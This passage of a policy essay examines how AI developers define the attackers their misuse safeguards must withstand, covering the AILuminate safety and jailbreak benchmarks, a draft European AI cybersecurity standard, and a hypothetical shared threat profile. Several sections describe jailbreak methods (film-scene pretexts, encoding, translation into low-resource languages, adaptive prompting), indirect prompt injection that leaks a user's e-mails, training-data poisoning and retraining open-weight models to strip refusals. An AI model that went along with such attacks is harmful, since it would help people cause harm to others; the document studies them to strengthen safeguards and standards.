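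The oversight condition excludes much misuse. If a gang uses a model to plan and write an attack on a power grid but directs each step itself, the attack probably falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. The exclusion for public information is better drafted than some of the companies' own baselines. It counts only sources other than AI models, so a developer can't argue that its model adds nothing new because a competitor's model already gives the same answer. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

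## AILuminate and a proposed protection profile for AI systems

The EU code and the White House accord leave developers to decide which attackers their safeguards must stop. Two technical efforts have tried to write something more specific that many AI products could share. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, addresses harm that people might do with a chatbot's help by grading chatbots on how often they give harmful answers. A proposed protection profile for machine-learning systems, on the programme of the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome for 1 October 2026, would protect those systems from attackers. Neither specifies which attackers a developer must prevent from using a model to cause a catastrophe.

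### Twelve hazards and two kinds of user

MLCommons launched AILuminate on 4 December 2024, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers general-purpose chatbots and 12 hazards.

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
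| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; hate; privacy; defamation; intellectual property |
| Dependent on context | Sexual content; specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law |

The physical and non-physical hazards are meant as a minimum for every provider in every region. A company may leave out a context-dependent hazard that doesn't matter for its product.

Each hazard's definition separates acceptable answers from "violating" ones. A chatbot may describe chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or powerful explosives, for example, but it may not enable, encourage or endorse making them. It may give general information that anyone could find with a search engine, unless the user shows malicious intent, but it may not assemble that information into a plan for a crime. Hacking gets much less attention, as one example in a list of non-violent crimes that also includes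 fraud, arson and drug offences.

The test prompts imitate two kinds of user, either of whom may be malicious or vulnerable. Naive users ask directly for what they want, while knowledgeable users add a simple pretext, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. MLCommons hired three suppliers to write 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for a secret official test. Each half has 1,000 prompts per hazard.

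The benchmark leaves out expert attackers, who study a chatbot's answers and adjust their next prompt. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that such attackers would get "a substantially higher unsafe rate". The difference could be large. In a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, software that adapted prompts to the model under attack raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

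AILuminate also excludes bias, environmental impact and conversations longer than one question and one answer. For health, legal and financial advice, evaluators check whether the chatbot includes a disclaimer but not whether the advice is correct. A chatbot could therefore suggest the wrong dose of a medicine and still pass if it told the user to ask a doctor. ETSI's antivirus draft has a similar gap, since it does not require products to be good at finding viruses.

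Ghosh and colleagues disclose most of these exclusions. They also concede that there was no public comment period, which even the USB profile had. In an appendix on how benchmarks can mislead people, they say they had not adopted one precaution, a prominent statement that the prompts cover only a small part of what users might type. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers worked to fix problems in an earlier version, and that people found many more problems in the following months.

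### What a grade means

A group of language models judges each answer, and people check a small sample. MLCommons keeps the details of this system secret so that developers cannot build a copy into their products and filter out exactly the answers that would lose marks. It then compares the tested chatbot with a reference:

Relative score = percentage of violating answers from the chatbot ÷ percentage from the reference system

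MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring models that are small and openly available, and using the worse of their scores. A relative score between 0.5 and 1.5 earns a "Good". If the reference system gives violating answers to 2% of prompts, a chatbot that does so for 2.5% is also Good. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, which is violating answers to 0.1% of prompts.

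Most grades therefore show how a chatbot compares with small open models, not whether it is safe enough for a particular use. The standard should rise as those models improve, but like the minimum in a collaborative profile, it depends on what existing products can do.

The overall grade also counts every violating answer equally, whether it helps somebody make nerve gas or merely lacks a disclaimer. A chatbot could give 12 violating answers to the 12,000 official prompts and still be graded Excellent, even if all 12 concerned weapons. A buyer would see the problem only by checking the separate grade for weapons.

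### Adding jailbreaks

In October 2025, MLCommons widened the scope with a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, described in *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first gave a chatbot 1,200 AILuminate prompts unchanged. They then rewrote every prompt with each of a set of known jailbreak techniques and tested the chatbot again. The "resilience gap" is the difference between the percentages of acceptable answers in the two tests.

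Some techniques present the request as part of a story, for instance by claiming that the user is directing a film and needs a realistic scene. Others disguise it in code or translate it into a language in which the chatbot has had little safety training. The draft left out attacks in which a computer searches for the wording most likely to defeat a particular model. It therefore extended its scope to people who copy a published jailbreak, but still excluded experts who develop their own.

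Across the 39 text models the team tested, an average of 79.9% of answers were acceptable before the attacks and 60.1% afterwards. For indiscriminate weapons, the figure fell from 79.9% to 56.4%. Thirty-five models received a lower grade under attack, including six that dropped two levels, and none scored better. In a smaller test of five models that accept images as well as text, acceptable answers fell from 83.3% to 58.0%.

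Some of the drop may come from judging errors. A single language model judged the answers, and in a trial on 921 examples altered with the jailbreak techniques, it missed 17.1% of violating answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones. At that rate, a chatbot that gave only acceptable answers under attack would score about 70%. The average score on the unchanged prompts was almost 80%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of those answers, and its mistakes probably account for part of the gap. Goel and colleagues considered this accuracy too low for a finished benchmark, but thought the results stable enough to estimate grades.

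The averages also hide how much the techniques differ. Two were very effective and one made almost no difference, but the score weights them equally, whereas an attacker would use whichever worked best. Goel and colleagues say that the grades are not an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. By contrast, a smart card fails its evaluation if a laboratory finds even one attack that is too easy.

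MLCommons described the attacks privately to the models' owners but did not publish them or name the papers they came from. Readers of the jailbreak results have only a general survey of techniques and cannot tell which ones the team used. ENISA's smart card catalogue, by contrast, at least outlines each type of attack.

MLCommons (2026) followed in February with version 0.7, a method that starts from a classification of jailbreaks instead of an ad hoc collection of prompts. It still covered only single prompts. The team had planned version 1.0 for the first quarter, but *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) appeared in October. Its author affiliations include Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta.

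### Who took part and who was graded

The working group behind AILuminate is open to anyone and decides matters such as the list of hazards by consensus. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists the organisations whose staff have taken part, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, universities, and nonprofits such as SaferAI. A foundation owned by a Singapore government agency is a partner, and one contributor to the 2025 paper worked at the European Commission's AI Office. This is roughly the mix of people that an international technical community is meant to have under Common Criteria, but no group of governments has to endorse the working group or decide whether to use its results.

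For version 1.0, MLCommons graded models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because the public was most interested in them. Sponsors could also have their models included. For the jailbreak draft, MLCommons tested only models that anyone can download and did not name them. Buyers could not use those results to choose a product, and the tests did not measure how well the leading closed models resist jailbreaks.

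MLCommons reports that it has benchmarked 109 models, but names no developer that has promised to reach a certain grade before releasing a model. A company can send engineers to the working group, or have its chatbot graded, without committing to anything. Goel and colleagues suggest that companies set a maximum resilience gap for each hazard as a condition of release, but each company would choose its own.

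Participants in the MLCommons group have also supported other lists of risks. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced a safety index alongside a risk taxonomy developed with two of them, NVIDIA and Microsoft. The index combines five tests, none of which is AILuminate. It starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons and offensive hacking, and leaves out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement. It also rewards models for answering harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything won't get the best score.

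MLCommons has some power over companies that advertise their grades. A company may not keep using a result if it changes the model, its standing instructions or its safety features after the test. If it does, MLCommons can restrict its use of MLCommons trademarks, correct the record publicly or ban the product permanently. The payment terminal researchers wanted similar control over the name "Common Criteria".

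### A protection profile for machine learning

The proposed protection profile starts from the security of the AI system itself. It is meant to be modular and to apply to machine-learning systems of any kind, according to the ICCC conference programme entry *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026). In contrast to existing evaluations that concentrate on exploiting the model, laboratories would carry out vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing, as they do for other products, but with a focus on assets specific to AI.

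This would let laboratories use skills they already have. For example, a tester might break into a server and alter a model's training data without knowing much about machine learning. The approach seems less suited to jailbreaks, because a jailbreaker needs only the access that every user has.

The abstract names no assets or threats. For the assets, it refers to prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems. The draft, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), comes from a joint committee of two European standards bodies and is meant to support the EU AI Act. It is mainly for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, but developers can apply it to others. The public could comment until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards body.

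The draft includes a binding annex of AI-specific assets and sets out measures against five kinds of problem:

- An attacker corrupts the data used to train a model.
- An attacker tampers with ready-made components that a developer builds into a model.
- An attacker makes small changes to an input so that the model gets it wrong, for instance by adding a pattern to a picture.
- An attacker extracts confidential information from a model, such as training data or its hidden instructions.
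- An attacker exploits flaws in the model.

For each of these, there are measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and limit attacks. A separate clause deals with generative AI. Ordinary computer security is outside the scope, so protecting a model from a thief who breaks into the company's network would mostly fall to other standards.

A developer that follows the draft still has a lot of freedom. It uses the draft's methods to identify which threats are relevant to its system, and can replace a measure that is not reasonably attainable if it justifies the alternative in its documentation. A protection profile could reduce this freedom by fixing one security problem definition for everyone. But a single profile for chatbots, medical scanners and spam filters would probably have to describe threats very broadly, or leave the specific ones to modules. If it used modules, buyers would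 need to check which ones a certificate included, as they do with firewalls.

The abstract mentions no national scheme or international technical community behind the proposal, and there is no public sign yet that one has started its own AI profile. Without an endorsed community, the proposal cannot become a collaborative profile. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of why products fail Common Criteria evaluations, lists AI systems, cloud services and continuously updated products among the field's open problems, and many chatbots fall into all three categories.

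### Harm to the system and harm through it

The table compares what the AILuminate tests and the draft European standard cover. The middle column is based on version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark.

| Case | AILuminate safety test | Jailbreak benchmark | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody asks a chatbot directly how to make a nerve agent | Covered | Covered in the first round | Not an attack on the system |
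| The same person uses a jailbreak copied from a website | Only simple pretexts | Covered if it is one of the chosen techniques | Probably covered as "direct prompt injection" |
| An expert spends weeks developing a new jailbreak | Not covered | Not covered | May depend on the attacker assumed in testing |
| A web page contains hidden instructions that make an AI assistant leak its user's e-mails | Not covered | Not covered | Covered as "indirect prompt injection" |
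| A criminal corrupts the training data of a bank's fraud detector | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Jailbreaks are the main overlap. The draft standard defines direct prompt injection as an attack in which somebody enters instructions to make an AI system behave contrary to its intended use, which describes most jailbreaks. But it defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", and a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot might not count as one. In the first row, the user doesn't attack the system. If the chatbot answers the question, the system is still secure, and the harm is to somebody else.

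AILuminate covers that case, but it is of little use for judging catastrophic risk. Ghosh and colleagues write that their list of hazards "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". A chatbot that encourages a would-be poisoner but gives useless instructions fails the prompt, just like one that gives a working recipe. The frontier AI companies' thresholds, however, depend on whether the recipe would work and whether the person could follow it.

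Combining the two efforts would not fill this gap. The AILuminate tests would not cover a well-funded team that spent months getting past a model's safeguards. The draft standard might treat the team's jailbreaks as attacks, but it defines cybersecurity risk as loss or disruption from an incident affecting the AI system. That definition does not necessarily include the weapon the team was trying to build.

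## Whether a shared misuse profile could stop AI developers choosing their own exclusions

AI developers, governments and standards groups broadly agree on the main dangers, but seldom on which attackers a developer's safeguards must withstand. A protection profile for misuse could settle that question for every developer. A developer that wanted to exclude patient, expert attackers would have to persuade its competitors and government specialists, and the public could read the result. The developers could still agree on exclusions that suit them all, as the USB drive community did when it assumed that computers are free of malware. A profile would therefore need rules about who takes part, what they publish and whether a developer may go beyond the agreed list.

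### How the cases compare

| Case | Who drafts | Are exclusions public? | What compels adoption | Who adds new attacks | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 profile | National Security Agency | Yes, mostly as assumptions | Nothing at the time | The agency | Used 1985 requirements in 2002 |
| Drive and network device profiles | Vendors, laboratories and governments | Yes, in the text and assumptions | Government purchasing, where a government endorses the profile | The community, in a new version | 20 months to nine and a half years between major versions |
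| Smart cards | Chip makers | Yes, but details of attacks are secret | Large buyers, and EU rules for the highest grades | Vendors, laboratories and certification bodies | Twelve years for the profile; the attack list changes separately |
| British payment terminals | The banks' trade association | The evaluation report was secret | The banks' list of approved terminals | No known standing group | Unknown |
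| Cyber Resilience Act standards | ETSI working groups; national bodies vote | Yes, but scattered through the text | EU law, from December 2027 | ETSI, in a new version | First drafts in about 18 months |
| Company frameworks | Each developer | In part | Mostly the developer's own promise | The developer | At any time |
| Frontier Model Forum thresholds | Member companies | Only thresholds with consensus appear | Nothing | The members | Two reports in nine months |
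| EU code of practice | Chairs appointed by the Commission | Companies' scenarios may stay confidential | Signing is optional, but the AI Act applies anyway | Each company, in its scenarios | Eight months from first draft to final text |
| White House accord | The government and six companies | Reported terms describe no attackers | Nothing | Not specified | First deadlines three months after signing |
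| AILuminate | An open working group | Mostly, but the jailbreaks are secret | Nothing | MLCommons | A year from jailbreak draft to version 1.0 |

Smart cards come closest to combining public exclusions, pressure to adopt and a quick way to add attacks. The AI documents already change quickly, but their main weakness is that a developer can narrow its framework in a new version without outside approval. The EU code has legal force but lets each company choose which attackers to consider, while AILuminate has an open drafting group but no way to make developers reach a particular grade. A misuse profile could combine the code's legal backing with an open drafting group like AILuminate's, and keep its list of attacks in a separate document, as the smart card industry does.

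### Proposals for shared AI threat lists

Several authors have proposed parts of such a system. MITRE ATLAS, a public database run by the nonprofit MITRE, catalogues attacks on AI systems. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar catalogue of the ways malicious people use AI models against others. It suggests that MITRE, the Frontier Model Forum or AI developers compile the catalogue from real incidents and research into possible methods.

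Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared how twelve developers described attackers in policies published by April 2026. Magic was unusually precise, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Other companies used labels such as "well-resourced" without defining them. Several, including Cohere and Nvidia, described no attackers for either weapons or cyberattacks.

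Zhang proposes that every developer describe attackers by the same six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. Zhang's examples include a radicalised graduate researcher who knows microbiology but has little money or skill with AI, and a criminal gang of five with more money and AI skill but little knowledge of its target. A policy that called both "moderately capable" would obscure that each calls for different tests of the model. The researcher might want help with planning, while the gang would mainly use a model to fill gaps in its knowledge.

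Under this proposal, developers would publish descriptions of attackers in their safety policies and explain, for each new model, how their tests matched those descriptions. An outside body would audit both documents and keep a public register. This would make developers' claims much easier to compare, but each developer would still choose which attackers to describe. For example, a developer could fill in all six attributes for a biology student and leave out trained virologists.

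Neither proposal calls for developers, laboratories and governments to negotiate a protection profile for misuse. The sample profile and worked example below are hypothetical, and the argument for them goes further than either proposal.

### What a misuse profile might contain

A full profile would need to list many threats, with requirements and tests for each. Four sample entries are enough to show the level of detail.

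| Entry | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Threat | A person with an undergraduate science education, working alone for several weeks with an ordinary customer account and published jailbreaks, gets help from the model that enables them to make a biological weapon |
| Threat | Up to five criminals with moderate hacking skills, several paid accounts and a month to adapt their requests use the model to disable systems that a hospital needs to treat patients |
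| Assumption | Attackers can reach the model only through the developer's own service and have no copy of it |
| Explicit exclusion | The safeguards need not withstand a government programme with specialist staff and months to prepare |

Each threat specifies the attackers' skill, numbers, access and time, so a laboratory would know roughly how much effort to put into testing. Zhang points out that a tester must decide whether to give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred, and that the right number depends on how much time and money the attacker has. The wording also makes gaps easier to see. The biology student in the sample uses only published jailbreaks, so the threat clearly excludes a student who invents a new one.

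The assumption implicitly excludes attackers who steal the model and employees who leak it. The drafters should therefore name both cases in the list of exclusions, where a reader would look for them, and refer to whatever separate security standard covers theft.

### When the attacker is a customer

A company that buys a firewall wants it to resist attackers, so it has a reason to read the profile. With misuse, the attacker is often a paying customer, and the people at risk may never have used the model. A misuse profile therefore can't make some of the assumptions that IT profiles rely on. For example, the drive encryption profile assumes that users follow their training, but a misuse profile that assumed honest customers would exclude the threat it was meant to cover.

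Common Criteria also makes the buyer responsible for the product's operating environment. The public cannot take on that responsibility for AI models. If a misuse profile assumed that suppliers check who is ordering dangerous biological materials, someone other than the model's customers would have to ensure that the suppliers did so.

Testing is also harder. A laboratory can check whether a drive's files can be read without the password, but it cannot have somebody build a weapon to see whether a model's help was good enough, so it has to use substitutes. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only ordinary Internet search. The results of such trials depend heavily on the participants, the time allowed and the tasks. A shared profile could set some of these conditions, so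 that one developer did not test its model with students for an afternoon while another used postdoctoral researchers for a month.

The profile would also need to protect honest users. A developer could counter both sample threats by making its model refuse every question about biology or computer security, which would be bad for doctors and network administrators.

### Three developers and eight threats

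Suppose a drafting group identifies eight threats, and three developers each cover six of them.

| Developer | Covers now | Must add for the profile | Claim limited to the profile | Claim with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 7 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| C | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

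Threats 5 and 6 are the only ones that all three developers cover. Anyone planning one of the other six attacks can use the model of a developer that left it out. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum standard for every developer's safeguards, partly because attackers can switch models in this way. The paper acknowledges that the standard leaves out some powerful attacks.

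A profile that lists threats 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7 would raise the number of threats that every developer covers from two to five. Each developer would have to add just one threat.

The profile could also make things worse. If each developer claims only what the profile requires, every claim shrinks from six threats to five. Threats 2, 4 and 8, each of which two developers used to cover, drop out of every claim. A developer might keep the safeguards against them anyway, but no laboratory would check those safeguards and the developer would have less reason to pay for them. Exact conformance would cause this because it stops vendors from adding threats of their own.

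If the profile allows additions, each developer can keep its original six threats and add the missing one, for a total of seven. The common floor is still five, but at least two developers now cover each of the eight threats. However, claims with different additions are harder to compare. The drafters could reduce this problem by including threats 2, 4 and 8 as options, with standard wording and tests.

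The example treats all eight threats as equally serious, but real threats would not be. If threat 8 were a pandemic and the others were forms of fraud, a profile that raised the minimum to five but left out threat 8 would be a bad trade.

### Agreement on the lowest common scope

Under a consensus rule, the three developers might accept only threats 5 and 6. Their profile would then require nothing new, and exact conformance would reduce each developer's claim from six threats to two. This risk is realistic because Kurth's operating system group reached agreement in much the same way.

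However, each developer in the example already covers four of the profile's five threats. Developer A might object to threat 7, but B and C already pay for safeguards against it and would presumably like their competitor to do the same. B is similarly outnumbered on threat 1, and C on threat 3. The three could agree to each cover one more threat.

Such a deal is much less likely for a threat that no developer covers, because all would have the same reason to object. For instance, most members of the Frontier Model Forum have no threshold for help to highly skilled hackers. Government specialists and outside researchers would have to propose these threats. The group should have to publish every proposal it rejects, with its reasons. This would not force the developers to agree, but readers could see which threats were left out to reach consensus.

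### Industry pressure on the nuclear regulator

Government involvement does not by itself protect a threat scope from industry pressure. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, examined how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided which attackers a power plant must be able to withstand. The commission's description of these attackers, called the design basis threat, specifies their number, training, weapons and tactics. The commission tests plants against it with mock attacks.

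After the attacks of September 2001, the commission's threat analysts drafted a tougher version, which they sent to plant owners, state governments and others in January 2003. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, several weapons and the inclusion of a violent insider. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year.

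The analysts then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped some of the weapons. They kept the violent insider and one disputed weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s. In April 2003 the commissioners, who made the final decision, removed that weapon and one other. They also allowed plants to reduce the insider threat through measures such as background checks and drug tests.

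Officials told GAO that they had made the changes after further analysis of intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not because the industry objected. GAO did not disprove this, but it concluded that the process made the changes appear to reflect what the industry considered feasible rather than the terrorist threat. It also found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop. Officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

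Letting developers negotiate a misuse profile would create the same doubt. If the group dropped a threat after a developer complained about the cost of defending against it, outsiders could not tell whether the threat was unrealistic or just expensive to defend against. GAO recommended that the commission keep its analysts away from industry feedback. GAO later reported that the analysts would now give senior managers an initial assessment before anyone collected comments, and that another branch would evaluate those comments first.

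A misuse drafting group could work in the same order. Experts with no stake in the developers would publish the threats they considered realistic, and the developers would then estimate the cost of countering each one. The group could still drop a threat because it was too expensive to counter, but it would have to say so. Outsiders could then compare the experts' list with the final one, which they could not do for nuclear plants because the commission kept the details of the design basis threat secret.

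The nuclear rules also make others responsible for some of the attacks they exclude. Plants do not have to repel air attacks, which the commissioners described as primarily the federal government's responsibility. Since 1967, the rules have excluded attacks by an "enemy of the United States", originally because officials worried about Cuba. A misuse profile that excluded government hackers could similarly name the agency developers should alert when they find such hackers using a model.

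### Competition law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the developers would be negotiating with their main rivals. The online law and national security forum Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not cooperating more. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission added to the uncertainty by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Lawfare, a similar publication, notes that a cautious company may avoid even lawful cooperation if it thinks regulators might take action.

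The concern became more concrete in 2026 with a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse but also suggests how companies could structure safety talks.

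Developers that use a misuse profile to agree only on which attackers to test against can each still decide what to release, when and at what price. A joint slowdown, which a profile would not require, reduces what customers can buy. One view that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation, so companies need no exemption. A profile would probably fit that description better than a joint slowdown.

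A shared misuse profile would still carry some legal risk. Large developers could write requirements so expensive that small ones could not meet them, or agree not to do business with companies that did not take part. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, has asked the US agencies to confirm that they will weigh the benefits of joint safety standards against any harm to competition, provided that the standards remain open and do not discriminate. The rules for collaborative profiles already require openness and impartiality, which would help reduce the risk.

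The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a July bill, would offer limited protection. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only for a defined AI security purpose. The bill would not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. It covers sharing information and assistance, and it is unclear whether negotiating a common set of requirements would count. The developers' lawyers would probably want written guidance from the agencies before the first meeting.

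### Slow drafting and incomplete lists

If an AI profile took as long to write as the USB profile, it would describe models that nobody used any more. A legal deadline would help, as it did at ETSI. The drafters could also limit the profile to attackers and harms, which change slowly, and keep jailbreak techniques in a separate catalogue that experts could update within months.

Hosted models are easier to update than smart cards, because a developer can change a model's filters in one place, whereas certified cards are already in people's wallets. A profile could therefore require the developer to retest its current models whenever experts added a serious attack to the catalogue, with certificates suspended for any models that failed.

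Faster drafting does not solve the problem of threats that nobody has thought of. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules for frontier AI, argues that threats are harder to list for frontier AI than for aircraft because people understand AI's risks so poorly. In aviation, American regulators anticipated that the pilots might become incapacitated, so they require an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit. The study considers a certification scheme for frontier AI unlikely to succeed without much more work on how to specify the requirements for a model.

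This is a good reason not to call a model safe just because it conforms to a profile, but a weaker argument against having a shared list, because each developer already relies on its own incomplete list, which fewer people have checked.

### Who would make developers adopt it

Chatbot users have little reason to ask for a certificate that mainly protects others from misuse by users like them. Government buyers have more influence. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that the potential value of US Defense Department AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. If governments bought only from developers that met the profile, the public would benefit too, because developers often sell the same model to everyone. But a department that needed a particular model might waive the requirement, since the certificate would do little for its own security.

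Regulators could make better use of a profile. The European Commission could ask every company that follows the EU code to explain why its scenarios omitted any threat on the published list. It could do this without a new law, but it could not simply treat the profile as binding. Auditors working under the White House accord could also use the profile instead of relying on each company's own standards.

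Developers also have their own reasons to want a profile. OpenAI and Anthropic have written clauses that depend on how their competitors' safeguards compare with theirs, and a common profile would give them a basis for that comparison. A developer might also accept an expensive safeguard more readily if its rivals had to adopt it too. Neither incentive would work on a company that wanted to attract customers with fewer restrictions. Such a company would adopt the profile only if the law or large buyers required it.

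### Open-weight and hosted models

The developer of a hosted model can filter requests and close suspicious accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot monitor these copies or take them back. Zhang therefore argues that describing attackers before release is particularly urgent for open-weight developers. Major open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published such descriptions.

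A single profile for hosted and open-weight models would either omit filters and monitoring, which are important safeguards for hosted models, or require them from open-weight developers, who have no way to provide them. If there were two profiles instead, the open-weight group could choose an easier list of threats, and attackers could then use open-weight models for whatever that list left out.

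A better arrangement would be one list of threats with two sets of requirements, one for hosted models and one for open-weight models. The developer of a hosted model could stop the biology student with filters. An open-weight developer would have to show that its model could not help the student even after retraining, or state that it does not counter the threat. The sample assumption that attackers have no copy of the model would apply only to hosted models.

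Open-weight developers might reasonably complain that capable models could never meet these requirements. Zhang cites tests from August 2025 in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology problems relevant to weapons. Developers of hosted models would also gain commercially from strict rules for open-weight rivals, so they should not write those rules alone. Even so, a model that cannot counter a threat should not receive a certificate that suggests it can.

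### Whether publication helps attackers

A public list of threats and exclusions might help attackers. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) answers this objection for software and digital hardware. It argues that a threat model describes how a maker has secured a product, not how to break into it, and that if publishing the model would help an attacker, the product probably has a real weakness that the maker should fix. It adds that secrecy often fails against determined attackers. Iran presumably tried hard to hide the details of its Natanz nuclear site, yet the Stuxnet malware apparently succeeded there.

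Kohnfelder and Shostack allow makers to remove trade secrets and internal details. Central banks, for instance, disclose that banknotes have secret features without revealing what they are. But they advise makers to publish even the threats they have fully dealt with, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether anyone considered those threats. They also want makers to describe the mitigations, because customers cannot judge the work if they are told only that a threat is "covered".

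Governments are starting to ask for this information. Kohnfelder and Shostack cite Australian guidance that tells operators of industrial equipment to require a full threat model from suppliers. They also say that the Cyber Resilience Act in effect requires publication, because makers must include a risk assessment in their technical documentation. That seems too strong, since makers prepare this documentation for regulators. However, the Act also requires makers to tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could create significant security risks.

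Their argument fits ordinary software better than AI models. A software maker can usually fix a flaw before publishing, whereas an AI developer may know that patient experts can defeat its safeguards and have no way to prevent it. Ee and colleagues advise whoever keeps a catalogue of misuse methods to consider restricting access, because the catalogue could help malicious people. The two recommendations are compatible if the profile publicly describes attackers and harms while laboratories keep the working methods private. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' policies, similarly gives credit for publishing risk models with dangerous details removed. It gave one developer half marks for publishing general threat scenarios.

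Exclusions are more sensitive than threats because they reveal where the safeguards may stop working. But developers' separate frameworks already reveal some of this, and an attacker who compares them may learn which model to try. An exclusion that every developer shares doesn't help an attacker choose between models, though optional additions would bring back some of the differences that do. In the example with eight threats, anyone who read the three claims would see that only developer A leaves out threat 8. An attacker could also find that out by trying all three models, but the public couldn't easily learn it without the published claims.
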